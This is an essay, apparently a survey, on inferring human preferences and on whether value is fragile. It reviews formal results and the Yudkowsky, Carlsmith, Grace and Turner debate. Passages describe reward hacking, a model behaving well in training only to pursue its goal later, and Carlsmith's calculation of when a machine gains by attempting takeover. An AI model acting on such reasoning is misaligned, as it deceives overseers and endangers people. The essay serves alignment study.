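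Observing more behaviour does not remove the ambiguity that the proof identifies. Let $p(R)$ be the behaviour that a planner $p$ produces from a reward function $R$, and define the negative of the planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, so negating both the planner and the reward function leaves behaviour unchanged. For example, a woman who wants cake and pursues it competently stays at home when the café is closed, and so does a woman who wants to avoid cake but always does the opposite of what would serve her. Watching their choices about other cafés would not distinguish them, because they would act the same way each time.

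The assumption of rationality rules out the second woman. It can be very useful where people are good at getting what they want. Rawat and Rust report that researchers fitted a model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and that its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. But for the cake buyer, assuming rationality means assuming that she prefers cake, which is the point in dispute.

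### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This overcomes many proofs that learning is impossible without assumptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it does not overcome this one. They measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

Suppose the shortest program for her policy is a million bits long. We can turn any compatible pair into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply $p$ to $R$. If that instruction takes 50 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,950 bits. We can also turn a program for the policy into any of the three pairs in the table by adding a little code. The indifferent planner runs the program, and $R$ checks whether an action is the one the program outputs. If the added code takes 50 bits, these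 degenerate pairs are at most 1,000,050 bits long. They are therefore within 100 bits of the simplest explanation, although none of them contains a plausible account of her mistakes.

The sign-flipped version of a sensible reading is also simple. Code that picks the lowest score is as short as code that picks the highest, and a list of dislikes can be as short as a list of likes. Simplicity therefore gives us almost no reason to prefer the true pair to one that reverses all her wants.

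Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Such a pair would need to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to account for that difference.

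This shows that a reasonable pair is complex, but her policy is complex too. The shortest program for her policy might store her aims and biases and compute her actions from them. In that case, the reasonable pair could be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. Even a slight difference would matter, because in the standard formal version of Occam's razor each additional bit halves a theory's prior probability. A 100-bit disadvantage would make a degenerate pair's prior probability negligible. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's draft similarly complained that it put no upper limit on the constants in the proof, but found their defence of the complexity assumption convincing.

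So the argument from degenerate pairs is incomplete. It would be stronger if brains don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, since the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour would then be unlikely to contain the pair we want. The sign-flip argument doesn't depend on that conjecture. We can easily rule out a complete reversal by assuming that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. But we could instead reverse only her wants about sugar and treat her as competent in everything else, which brings back the original dispute about cake.

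Program length also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their result is false in some languages, such as one that encodes the reasonable pair as "0" and gives every other pair an extremely long program. They restrict the result to languages in which basic operations, such as finding a maximum or negating a function, take little code. A designer could choose a language that gives the reasonable pair a short program, but would first need to know which pair was reasonable.

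Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not penalise the indifferent planner, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but we could then use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in others, and divide the complexity however the rule requires.

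### Theories that make the same predictions

Physicists also face rival theories that no observation could tell apart, but this does not trouble them. Armstrong's essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes an imaginary theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer who believed in the angels would calculate the same satellite orbits as everyone else. Two interpretations of a person's preferences can likewise make identical predictions about behaviour, but a machine built to maximise the reward function from one may do something terrible according to the other.

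In the discussion of the essay, one commenter describes a man who drinks coffee but may not really want it, because he drinks it only to wake up. A machine that accepted this reading would help him cut down. The commenter adds that a person who has never tried heroin would probably enjoy it and seek more if he did. A machine could therefore conclude that he wants heroin and that avoiding it is his mistake. Each reading can predict the person's behaviour perfectly if we pair it with a suitable account of his irrationality.

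*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related contrast with Dennett, who recommends treating people as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict them. If we only want to predict someone, we can use whichever interpretation of her is most convenient, but to decide what to give her, we need to know which part of that interpretation describes what she wants.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) uses a simulation to show how much this can matter. Each day, a recommender chooses one of 1,000 videos for a user. The user watches it to the end with probability $e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$, where $\Delta_R$ measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and $\Delta_p$ how far it is from the user's irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. When the recommender was given both and maximised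 completed videos, users finished about 77% of the videos it chose. On a scale where doing something else is worth 0, those choices were worth about −2.4 to users. When it chose the video closest to users' preferences, they finished only about 46%, but the choices were worth about +3.

The −2.4 depends on which features Gorman and Armstrong stipulated were preferences and which were irrationalities. Their formula treats the two lists identically, so we could swap the labels without changing any prediction about what anyone watches. But we would then judge different videos to be good for him.

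### What the regret bound shows

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a designer who can't tell which reward function is right has no general guarantee of limiting the damage. They adapt a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies machines whose reward signals may be distorted. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum score. If any distortion is possible, the rewards the robot observes don't determine whether it should stand in the shower or bake a cake, since the reward for baking may be the distorted one.

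Suppose the machine sends either cake or fruit on each of seven evenings. Either the woman wants cake, which is then worth 1 an evening and fruit 0, or she wants fruit and the values are reversed. If the machine sends cake on $G$ evenings, it loses $7 - G$ in the first case and $G$ in the second. The two losses add up to 7, so one of them must be at least 3.5, which is half the worst possible loss. In general, with $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)$ for the loss from following policy $\pi$ when $R$ is the true reward function,

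$$\max_R \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi', R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

The general proof works the same way. It pairs every possible reward function with its reverse and relies on the machine's evidence being the same in both cases. Hedging can sometimes reach the limit exactly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, only one of which has value under the true reward function. A machine that alternates between the states gets half of the attainable value, whichever state that is.

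The bound requires that every reward function remain possible. Everitt and colleagues say that it "is not surprising", because if any distortion is possible, what the machine observes has no connection with the true reward. The bound also ignores probabilities. If there is a 99% chance that the woman wants cake, sending cake every evening has an expected loss of 0.07, but its worst-case loss is still 7.

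The bound also does not support fragility under misspecification. The two reward functions in the proof are exact opposites, while fragility concerns a proxy that is close to the true standard. If the machine's score for each evening is always within 0.05 of the true value, it loses at most 0.10 an evening by maximising its own scores, since it can overrate what it sends by 0.05 and underrate the alternative by 0.05. Everitt and colleagues consider an assumption of this kind but reject it because their examples violate it. In one example, a boat-racing program scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, and lost every race. The theorem does not address whether real errors are this small, which is an empirical question.

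### Speech, brains and shared judgement

People have evidence about each other besides purchases, such as the woman's statement that she wants to eat less sugar. But speaking is an action, so her remarks are part of her policy, and the indifferent planner reproduces them too. To use them as evidence of what she values, we must assume that she means them.

A policy records only what she does, so facts about how her brain produces that behaviour are new evidence, as the equivalent facts were for Alice's poker program. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that neuroscientists could distinguish a craving from a considered aim. But someone would still have to argue that the machine should serve the aim and not the craving.

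We might also learn about planners from evolution. Many apparent biases may be efficient shortcuts that suited our ancestors' environments, in which case we could work out what they were for. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would work only if human goals roughly matched what evolution selects for, and they don't. For example, people who use contraception are not mistaken about what they want, even though they have fewer children as a result.

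Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we nevertheless interpret each other all the time and often agree about who has made a mistake. They argue that since their theorem applies to human observers as well, people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. One example from Gorman and Armstrong is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that a person's moral values should outweigh her tastes when they conflict. They compare such assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning and conclude that an algorithm can't learn human values from unlabelled behaviour alone.

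The theorem allows every planner, including many that nobody would defend. Sensible interpreters might therefore still agree closely about a person's preferences, which would limit what the theorem proves about how much those preferences depend on interpretation.

Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence of disagreement is more relevant here. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Another study asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of survey questions can affect how people describe their own values. So we agree less easily about how much risk is reasonable than about the man who is shouting.

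### Methods that infer biases and rewards together

Researchers have nevertheless built systems that infer both biases and rewards from behaviour, but each needs an extra assumption. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner instead of specifying her biases in advance. They first assumed that she plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the planner in the sign-flipped pair can also stay the same across tasks. They therefore also assumed either that she is close to optimal or that they knew her true rewards on some tasks.

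The results were mixed. Learning the planner could produce better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network's inaccuracies outweighed the benefit. The additional assumptions also lead to different readings of the cake buyer. If we assume she is close to optimal, she probably wants the cake. If we know her rewards on other tasks, we might find that she often gives in to temptation and treat her purchase as weaker evidence that she wants the cake.

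In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples with known rewards and no explicit planner. They prove that, under standard assumptions and with unlimited data, no method can be more accurate. The method came close to the maximum score on a benchmark from Shah and colleagues and also worked on simulated robot tasks in which the demonstrations were far from optimal.

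The method requires the behaviour it interprets to come from the same distribution as its training examples. Researchers can know the reward in a robot task because they set the goal, but nobody sets the woman's goals when she goes shopping. Someone would have to label examples of other people's shopping with what those people really wanted, and the network would learn the labeller's opinion of what people who buy cake really want.

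A biased person's behaviour can sometimes reveal more about her preferences than a rational person's. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever she values, so we cannot learn from her path which of two rewards she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But we can learn from her path only if we already know that she is over-optimistic, and a wrong assumption about her biases can lead us to infer the wrong reward function.

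Prompting people can also help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses one set of demonstrations that people give without guidance and another that they give after being directed to features the first set left unclear. Its method allows people's rationality to differ between the two sets but assumes that their reward function stays the same. If the woman bought cake when left alone but fruit when reminded about sugar, this assumption would favour the explanation that she had overlooked the sugar. But she might have bought the fruit because the reminder embarrassed her.

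In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still finding out what she likes. In one version, they assume only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by guessing that her latest choice is the best one. But they prove that no method can guarantee recovering the rest of her reward function, because someone who has settled on her favourite dessert doesn't reveal how much worse the others are.

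They can recover more if she keeps making mistakes in a particular way. Suppose she chooses each dessert with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R}$, where $\hat R$ is her current estimate of its reward and $\beta$ here measures how reliably she picks the better option. As her estimates improve, how often she chooses each dessert reveals how much she values it relative to the others. With $\beta = 1$, for example, a dessert that she eventually chooses about 2.7 times as often as another is worth one unit more to her.

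Both versions assume that she eventually learns what is good for her and mostly chooses it. If she still buys cake most evenings after ten years, an observer using either version will conclude that she likes cake best, even if she has been lapsing the whole time.

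## The claim that value is fragile

A designer who has found out what someone values could still write it down slightly wrong. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that people could lose almost everything they value through a mistake of this kind. He claimed that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits human morals in detail, including what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards by which people revise their morals.

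Yudkowsky doesn't ask for the future to look familiar. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thinks that if the inheritance breaks, the result will be dull. Imagine a mind with almost all human values except the dislike of repetition. It would find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure this last mind is possible.)

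An intelligent mind would not necessarily need human boredom, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. A machine with a million evenings to fill and a thousand ways to fill them could try each way once, then repeat the best one for the remaining 999,000 evenings. It would explore only to find the best evening. People want novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as a quirk of how we evolved.

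The comparison with a misdialled telephone number, from the first section, isn't in the 2009 essay. Yudkowsky was using it by May 2013, in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, where the example is his own telephone number. The comparison overstates his original claim, which allows for survivable errors. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* uses it for the weaker claim that losing a small part of our values *could* lead to results that most of us would now find unacceptable. A future can be unacceptable and still contain much value, so an argument for the wiki's claim may not support Yudkowsky's.

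### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky says that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his posts for the blog *Overcoming Bias*, so he leaves much of the argument unstated. The core of the argument has three premises.

1. What people value has several dimensions, such as novelty, experience and contact with reality.
2. Some of these dimensions are so important that a future without one of them is worth almost nothing, however much it contains of the others.
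3. A powerful optimiser does not restore what its goal omits.

If these are true, a powerful optimiser whose goal omits one of the crucial dimensions will produce a future worth almost nothing. We need two more premises to predict that this will happen.

4. The goals people give to powerful machines will omit a crucial dimension or contain some equally costly error.
5. A machine with such a goal will gain lasting control of the future.

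Premise 1 is close to the separate thesis that value is complex. In *complexity of value*, Yudkowsky describes value as a machine with many independent "gears", whereas good reasoning might in principle need only a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Complexity explains why a goal chosen at random would almost certainly miss what we care about. It doesn't show that a near miss is just as bad, so the argument also needs premise 2.

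Premise 2 is about how the dimensions combine. Suppose a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of ten dimensions. If its value is the average of the scores, losing one dimension lowers that value by at most a tenth of the maximum, but if its value is the product, losing one reduces it to zero. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that novelty and experience multiply the value of other things, since a discovery is worth little if nobody experiences it. But knowing that there are several dimensions isn't enough to determine which of them multiply.

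All five premises also assume a fixed human standard for judging the future. Yudkowsky accepts this. He says that changing our morals for the better requires a criterion of improvement, and that this criterion exists in human brains and nowhere else. One early commenter replied that his own values, though human, might not match a weighted sum of everyone's. He might therefore find a future horrifying even if it preserved human values, though he thought it would still be better than a galaxy of paperclips. (A machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible is the stock example of an alien goal.)

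### Two people with slightly different values

Joe Carlsmith (2024) takes up this worry in *An even deeper atheism*. Some of his friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of wonderful experiences inside a simulation. If they still held these views after reflection, by Yudkowsky's standard they would be little better than paperclip maximisers. Carlsmith asks why an argument against slightly different machines would not also apply to slightly different people.

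In a later essay that year, Carlsmith defines fragility in a way that covers both. He considers two agents, A and B, whose values differ slightly even after each has reflected on them. Value is fragile if we should expect a future optimised very intensely for A's values to have little value by B's. The definition in the first section fixes one standard and varies the proxy, whereas Carlsmith's lets either agent's values serve as the standard, so value may be fragile in one direction but not the other. For example, someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be delighted by a universe full of them, but someone who wants as many as possible would be disappointed by a universe with one.

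He separates fragility from "extremely non-convergent reflection", his name for the claim that people whose psychology differs slightly will end up with at least somewhat different values after reflecting. That claim concerns how different their considered values will be, while fragility concerns how much is lost through that difference once somebody optimises. Either claim can be true without the other. Two sisters, for example, might disagree a little about how much solitude a good life contains.

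| | The sisters agree after reflection | They still differ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| **Value is fragile** | Each would love the other's ideal future, but a machine with slightly different values would ruin it for both | Each would find the other's ideal future almost worthless |
| **Value is not fragile** | Each would love the other's ideal future, and a slightly different machine would do little harm | Each would find the other's ideal future nearly as good as her own |

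Carlsmith's best guess is that the hypothesis of extremely non-convergent reflection is false, at least for small variations on one person. He also says it would not surprise him if the futures other people would choose on reflection were very good by his own standards. He gives no proof of either, and in the earlier essay he calls strong convergence between people a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended.

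Non-convergent reflection is also different from interpretive instability. The sisters could end up with very different values after reflection even if everyone agreed about what each of them valued at every stage. They could also behave identically and leave an observer unsure whether both like cake or both give in to it. The two claims are more closely related when an interpreter takes a person's values to be the ones she would hold after reflection. She might reflect alone or with friends, for a week or for a century, and if the results differ, the interpreter has to choose which procedure counts.

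### Does losing one thing lose nearly everything?

Premise 2 rests mostly on examples, and Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, has pointed out that they are quite specific. Removing boredom is a drastic change, even if it takes only one line to describe. Elsewhere, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky makes a more general claim. He expects that if we had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what a machine produced from it would fall rapidly.

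The closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith has seen is a form of Goodhart's law called extremal Goodhart. Among ordinary dinners, those with less sugar might tend to be better for the woman in our example, so a machine that picks the dish with the least sugar from a restaurant menu would do fairly well. If the machine could instead assemble any substance, we could infer almost nothing from a perfect score about whether she could eat the result, because most substances contain no sugar and are not food. We should expect the result to be about as good for her as a substance picked at random. Similarly, the future that scores highest by a slightly wrong standard might be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

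Carlsmith doesn't think this is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The mathematical models in the next section are attempts to explain this.

The argument also assumes that a random arrangement of matter is bad, which is true by Yudkowsky's standard but not by every standard. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would be fairly content with a universe of paperclips or rocks, since neither can suffer. Carlsmith concludes that fragility applies much less to values focused on avoiding bad things, as long as most of the ways a machine could steer the future don't produce those things. By such a standard, premise 2 fails for most of what people enjoy, because a future without novelty or discovery would be little worse.

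### Does an optimiser leave out what its goal omits?

A machine whose goal omits something people value might not destroy it. If its only goal were to make paperclips, for example, it might make them on Mars and leave us alone. Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, gives a reason to doubt that it would leave us alone in his review of the debate that Grace started. A future that people would find decent takes matter and energy, which are also useful for most other goals, so a powerful machine would usually achieve more of its goal by taking them.

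This reasoning is weaker if the machine's values need few resources. A machine whose only goal is to have at least one paperclip can make one and stop. Carlsmith also considers a machine with several goals that can get 99% of its possible value from a small amount of resources and needs whole galaxies only for the last 1%. If taking the galaxies had no downside, it would still take them. But it would lose little by leaving them to us, so even a slight concern for people might be enough to stop it.

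Another of Carlsmith's exceptions is the case where A cares at least somewhat about how things go by B's standard. A's optimising then makes things better by that standard too. How much better depends on how many resources B needs. Suppose a machine leaves people 1% of all resources. If the value of a human future is proportional to its resources, people still lose 99% of what they could have had. But if people could get 90% of what they want from 0.1% of the resources, they lose no more than 10%.

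Carlsmith adds that the concern has to be strong enough to affect what the machine does, since a person may wish every ant well and still build a house on an anthill. The machine also has to know how to help people by their own standards without mixing in its own preferences.

MIRI proposed something similar in 2013 under the name indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Programmers would have the machine study how people make decisions and work out what those people would want if they knew more and reflected well, instead of listing values themselves. If two projects both did this correctly, MIRI hoped the results would be about equally good, even if one project's researchers were 20% kinder. Such a goal could include boredom even if nobody listed it. Errors could instead come from the method the machine uses to work out what people want.

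### Would a learned goal have the same gaps?

In "But exactly how complex and fragile?" (2019), Grace challenges premise 4. In the usual illustrations, a person tries to write down everything that matters and forgets consciousness. She compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system that has seen many faces also makes errors, but it is unlikely to leave out nostrils, and most of the time we would accept what it produces as very like a face. She guesses that learned values would similarly preserve much more of what we value than anything a person could write down.

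John Wentworth's reply to Grace drew the most support. He argued that two descriptions of value might seem close together to us but lie far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, or the reverse. Nobody knows which measure of closeness is relevant or how to formalise it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at learning useful measures of closeness. He predicted that a network trained on rich enough data, including touch and sound, would learn roughly the human concept of a tree.

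Wentworth agreed about trees but didn't expect the same for values. He and Shah were also asking different questions. Shah was predicting what would happen, whereas Wentworth thought a prediction nobody could verify was useless for safety. He compared relying on one to building the world's longest bridge based on how earlier bridges had fared, without running a simulation. Grace's argument is also a prediction, so it can lower our estimate of the chance of a ruinous error but doesn't rule one out.

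Another commenter proposed searching for the image that a network rates as most like a cat and checking whether it looks like a cat to us, instead of asking whether the network recognises cats. The commenter quoted research suggesting that it often wouldn't, because searching directly for images that strongly activate a network tends to produce noise and meaningless patterns. A network can therefore have a good concept of ordinary cats and still give its highest score to something that isn't a cat. The same thing could happen if a powerful machine searched for the future that a learned concept of value rated highest.

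Another worry about premise 4 is that training might not keep a machine's goal close to ours. One commenter noted that if a machine behaves well in training only to achieve its goal later, its good behaviour no longer depends on what that goal is. Training would then do nothing to correct the goal, which could be entirely wrong instead of slightly wrong. This would be bad for people, but it would not be evidence for fragility, which concerns small errors.

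### Values that nobody maximises

Turner later questioned whether a machine with learned values would conduct such a search. In a 2022 essay, he describes values as influences on decisions. A person who values candy has thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for candy when she sees it, planning to get some when she is hungry, and salivating when she hears the word. If she stopped salivating at the word, she would still value candy. Similarly, a student who cares slightly more about grades and another who cares slightly more about learning will probably both study and do well. On this view, values don't have to be correct in every part to have roughly the right effects.

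Turner contrasts two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard. The second child has a reason to look for plans that would fool her, so she can control him only if her judgement is reliable for every plan he can think of. The first child has no such reason. If he noticed that a line of thought would trick him into believing he was working when he wasn't, he would avoid it, because he would get less work done if he followed it. Turner expects machines that can reflect on their own thinking to avoid their own blind spots for the same reason.

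This replies to premise 3's idea of an optimiser and to the search for the perfect cat by showing that an agent can pursue something competently without seeking out cases where its concept fails. Turner accepts that a machine that maximises an imperfect score will exploit the imperfections. He also concedes that he has no satisfactory program for the kind of reflective agent he describes, so it remains open whether training would produce one.

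Turner's argument also applies only to values a machine already has. In his example, if we replaced every reference to candy in the person's dispositions with one to flowers, she would pursue flowers. He says a superintelligent machine in sole charge of the future would be fatal if it valued paperclips and cared nothing for us. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom doesn't dislike repetition, so it has no such dislike for reflection to preserve. Turner's reply therefore works best against the claim that many small inaccuracies would be ruinous, and it mostly doesn't answer the original examples.

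### Fragility and the difficulty of alignment

Grace also disputes premise 5. If a machine doesn't take over suddenly, people can go on correcting it and building better ones. The outcome then depends on whether flawed machines push the future off course faster than people can steer it back. She points out that the world already has many imperfectly aligned agents, such as corporations, and forces that restrain them, such as law and social pressure. She thinks that even if the machines' values eventually became permanent, they might by then be good enough to produce a future we would recognise as wonderful, though not the best possible.

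In his review, written about a year later, Turner objects that this is about how hard alignment is, and that the fragility of value is a separate question. He treats fragility as how sensitive the outcome for people is to changes in the goals of powerful agents, given a starting point and a way for events to unfold. That sensitivity depends on the change and on the kind of agent. The same flawed goal might be ruinous in a machine that searches for the best possible score but tolerable in one that settles for a good enough score. Turner concludes that people who argue about whether value is fragile often disagree about which machines we will build.

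The distinction fits Grace's point about correction better than her point about faces. If people can correct a machine in time, value may still be fragile, but its fragility does less harm. In a comment that Turner praises, Steve Byrnes suggests that a machine might respect our wish to stay in control and ask permission before doing anything irreversible. People could then stay in control even if the machine's other values were slightly wrong. Grace's comparison with faces is about which errors learning tends to produce, and any claim about the loss from *typical* errors depends on that.

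Alignment could also be hard even if value is not fragile. Carlsmith observes that many different goals might lead to good futures, but we might control a machine's goals so poorly that it ends up with none of them. However, the fact that a machine could have many different goals does not show that we will fail to give it the right ones, just as a gun's ability to shoot at many targets does not show that we will fail to aim it.

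Carlsmith also doubts that powerful machines, or people with their help, will always optimise to extremes. Paperclips and human welfare diverge even under mild optimisation, because those goals are very different to begin with. He thinks it more realistic to compare a machine that is helpful, harmless and honest with one that has a slightly odd idea of what those words mean. In everyday situations the two might behave almost identically. Their behaviour would probably diverge only under much more extreme optimisation, and he thinks it an open question how extreme.

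Many people feel that fragility matters less if power is spread among several agents. Carlsmith finds this hard to justify. If one machine would fill the universe with paperclips, a dozen machines sharing it might fill it with paperclips, staples and thumbtacks. Such agents might constrain each other in ways that lead to something better, but he has not found a convincing account of how.

Finally, Carlsmith asks whether fragility gives a machine a reason to take control. If success were easy and certain, the machine might take over even if a world run by people gave it 99% of what it wanted, just to get the last 1%. Fragility matters more when the attempt could fail. Let success be worth 1 to the machine, failure 0, and a world run by people $w$. Setting aside any scruples about the means, the machine gains by trying if its chance of success is greater than $w$. If $w = 0.99$, it needs to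 be almost certain of success. But if its values differ slightly from ours and value is fragile for it as well as for us, the future people would build may be nearly worthless to it. If $w = 0.01$, a 2% chance of success would be enough.

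## When a small error in a specified value is costly

Yudkowsky described ruinous errors but did not measure their size. A designer might call an error small because it never changes a score by much, affects few outcomes, omits only one of the things that matter, or gives those things slightly wrong weights. The loss can range from negligible to total, depending on which of these the designer means.

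### A small error on every outcome

Suppose a proxy $V'$ differs from the standard $V$ by at most $e$ on every feasible outcome. A machine that maximises $V'$ then loses at most $2e$. With $x_V$ and $x_{V'}$ for the best feasible outcomes by $V$ and $V'$, as before,

$$\begin{aligned} V(x_V) &\le V'(x_V) + e \\ &\le V'(x_{V'}) + e \\ &\le V(x_{V'}) + 2e. \end{aligned}$$

The first and last lines use the limit on the error. The middle line holds because no feasible outcome scores higher on the proxy than $x_{V'}$. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the same proof for the expected values of policies.

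The loss can be as large as the bound allows. If two dinners are worth 10 and 8 to the woman in our example, a proxy with $e = 1$ could score both at 9. If the machine breaks the tie by choosing the dinner worth 8, she loses 2.

The bound holds however strongly the machine optimises. So if $e$ is small compared with the difference between the best and worst feasible outcomes, value is not fragile under errors of this kind. Real errors can therefore be ruinous only if they are large on at least some feasible outcomes.

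A designer can easily believe that the error is small everywhere, because nobody can check every outcome. The designer might compare the machine's scores with the woman's own on a thousand ordinary dinners and find that they never differ by much. But the bound requires the same accuracy on every dinner the machine could serve, including dishes nobody has thought of. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger on the policies that optimisation reaches. They add that the bound only limits loss as measured by $V$. If $V$ ignores her nut allergy, the machine could serve her nuts and the loss measured by $V$ could still be small.

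### A large error on a few outcomes

A designer who tests a sample of outcomes can estimate how often his proxy is wrong. Cross and colleagues ask what he can conclude if he knows only that errors are rare. Their simplest model has finitely many states of the world, and both people and the machine give each state a value from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). A proxy passes the test if it is wrong on at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states.

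In their example, a machine controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People most want both trains to go straight. A turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Switches | Value to people | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

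The machine is wrong about only one of the four states, but it will choose that one. A test with $\beta = 1/4$ would pass the machine.

More generally, if people regard no state as perfect, any test that lets a proxy be wrong about even one state also lets through a catastrophic proxy, meaning here one that drives true value to its minimum. A stricter test would accept only the true value function. The number of states doubles with each extra switch, so a junction with twenty switches has more than a million states, and a proxy could be right about 99.9999% of them and still lead to a crash.

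The test is more useful when some states are perfect. If nine states in a hundred are worth exactly 1, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about at least ten, because it has to mark down all nine perfect states and give the top score to the worst state. This holds whenever people's values take at least three different levels. But the guarantee is weaker than it seems, because a proxy counts as catastrophic only if *every* optimiser of it ends badly. Suppose a proxy is right about the nine perfect states but also gives the crash a score of 1, so that all ten tie for the top score. One machine might then choose the crash, but the proxy would not count as catastrophic, because another machine might choose a perfect state.

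Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, some catastrophic proxy passes this kind of test, however strict the test is. They represent states as points in a box, which could stand for the positions of a fixed number of atoms, and values vary continuously from 0 to 1. The test is the one from the first section, with a tolerance $\alpha$ and an error rate below $\beta$. The result holds for every true value function and for every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

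The proof constructs such a proxy by taking the true value function, finding its worst state, and adding a spike there that reaches 1. If the spike is thin enough, the test will almost never sample it. (The full proof also squeezes the rest of the function slightly and adds a thin dip to 0 elsewhere, so that the proxy still uses the whole scale.) Checking the worst state directly would not help much, because other proxies send the machine to a state almost as bad.

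This is consistent with the $2e$ bound. The proxy gives a score of 1 to a state worth 0, so $e = 1$ and the bound is 2, while the largest possible loss is 1.

The theorem also doesn't show that such proxies are likely. Cross and colleagues expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, they consider assuming that simpler functions are more likely, since there is evidence that machine learning favours them. But the result again depends on the choice of programming language, and a suitable choice can make the probability of a given function as large or as small as one likes.

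*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a result that applies to many proxies at once. It measures how many bits of information a proxy contains about the true reward, and proves that unless this number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will cause a catastrophe and would do better to ignore the proxy. Whether a learned proxy contains enough information presumably depends on how far people's judgements about familiar outcomes extend to unfamiliar ones, which is close to what Grace and her critics disagreed about.

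How soon an error does harm also depends on which outputs it affects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a small numerical model with a handful of possible outputs. It compares two proxies that each overrate outputs by up to 0.9. One overrates outputs that are rare at first, and the other overrates an output that is already common. The true reward starts at 0.31. When the overrated outputs are rare, choosing outputs by their proxy score raises the true reward to about 0.68 before stronger selection drives it towards 0.10. When the overrated output is common, the true reward falls from the start. The $2e$ bound is the same in both cases because the largest error is the same.

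### A missing attribute

In Yudkowsky's examples, the designer leaves out something that matters, such as novelty. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of mistake. It represents a state of the world as $L$ numbers, one for each attribute people care about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if its cost $C(s)$ is at most zero, where $C$ rises with every attribute. No attribute can fall below a fixed floor. The designer's proxy rewards only some of the attributes, and a robot gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

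If this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still raise its score by reducing that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy rewards.

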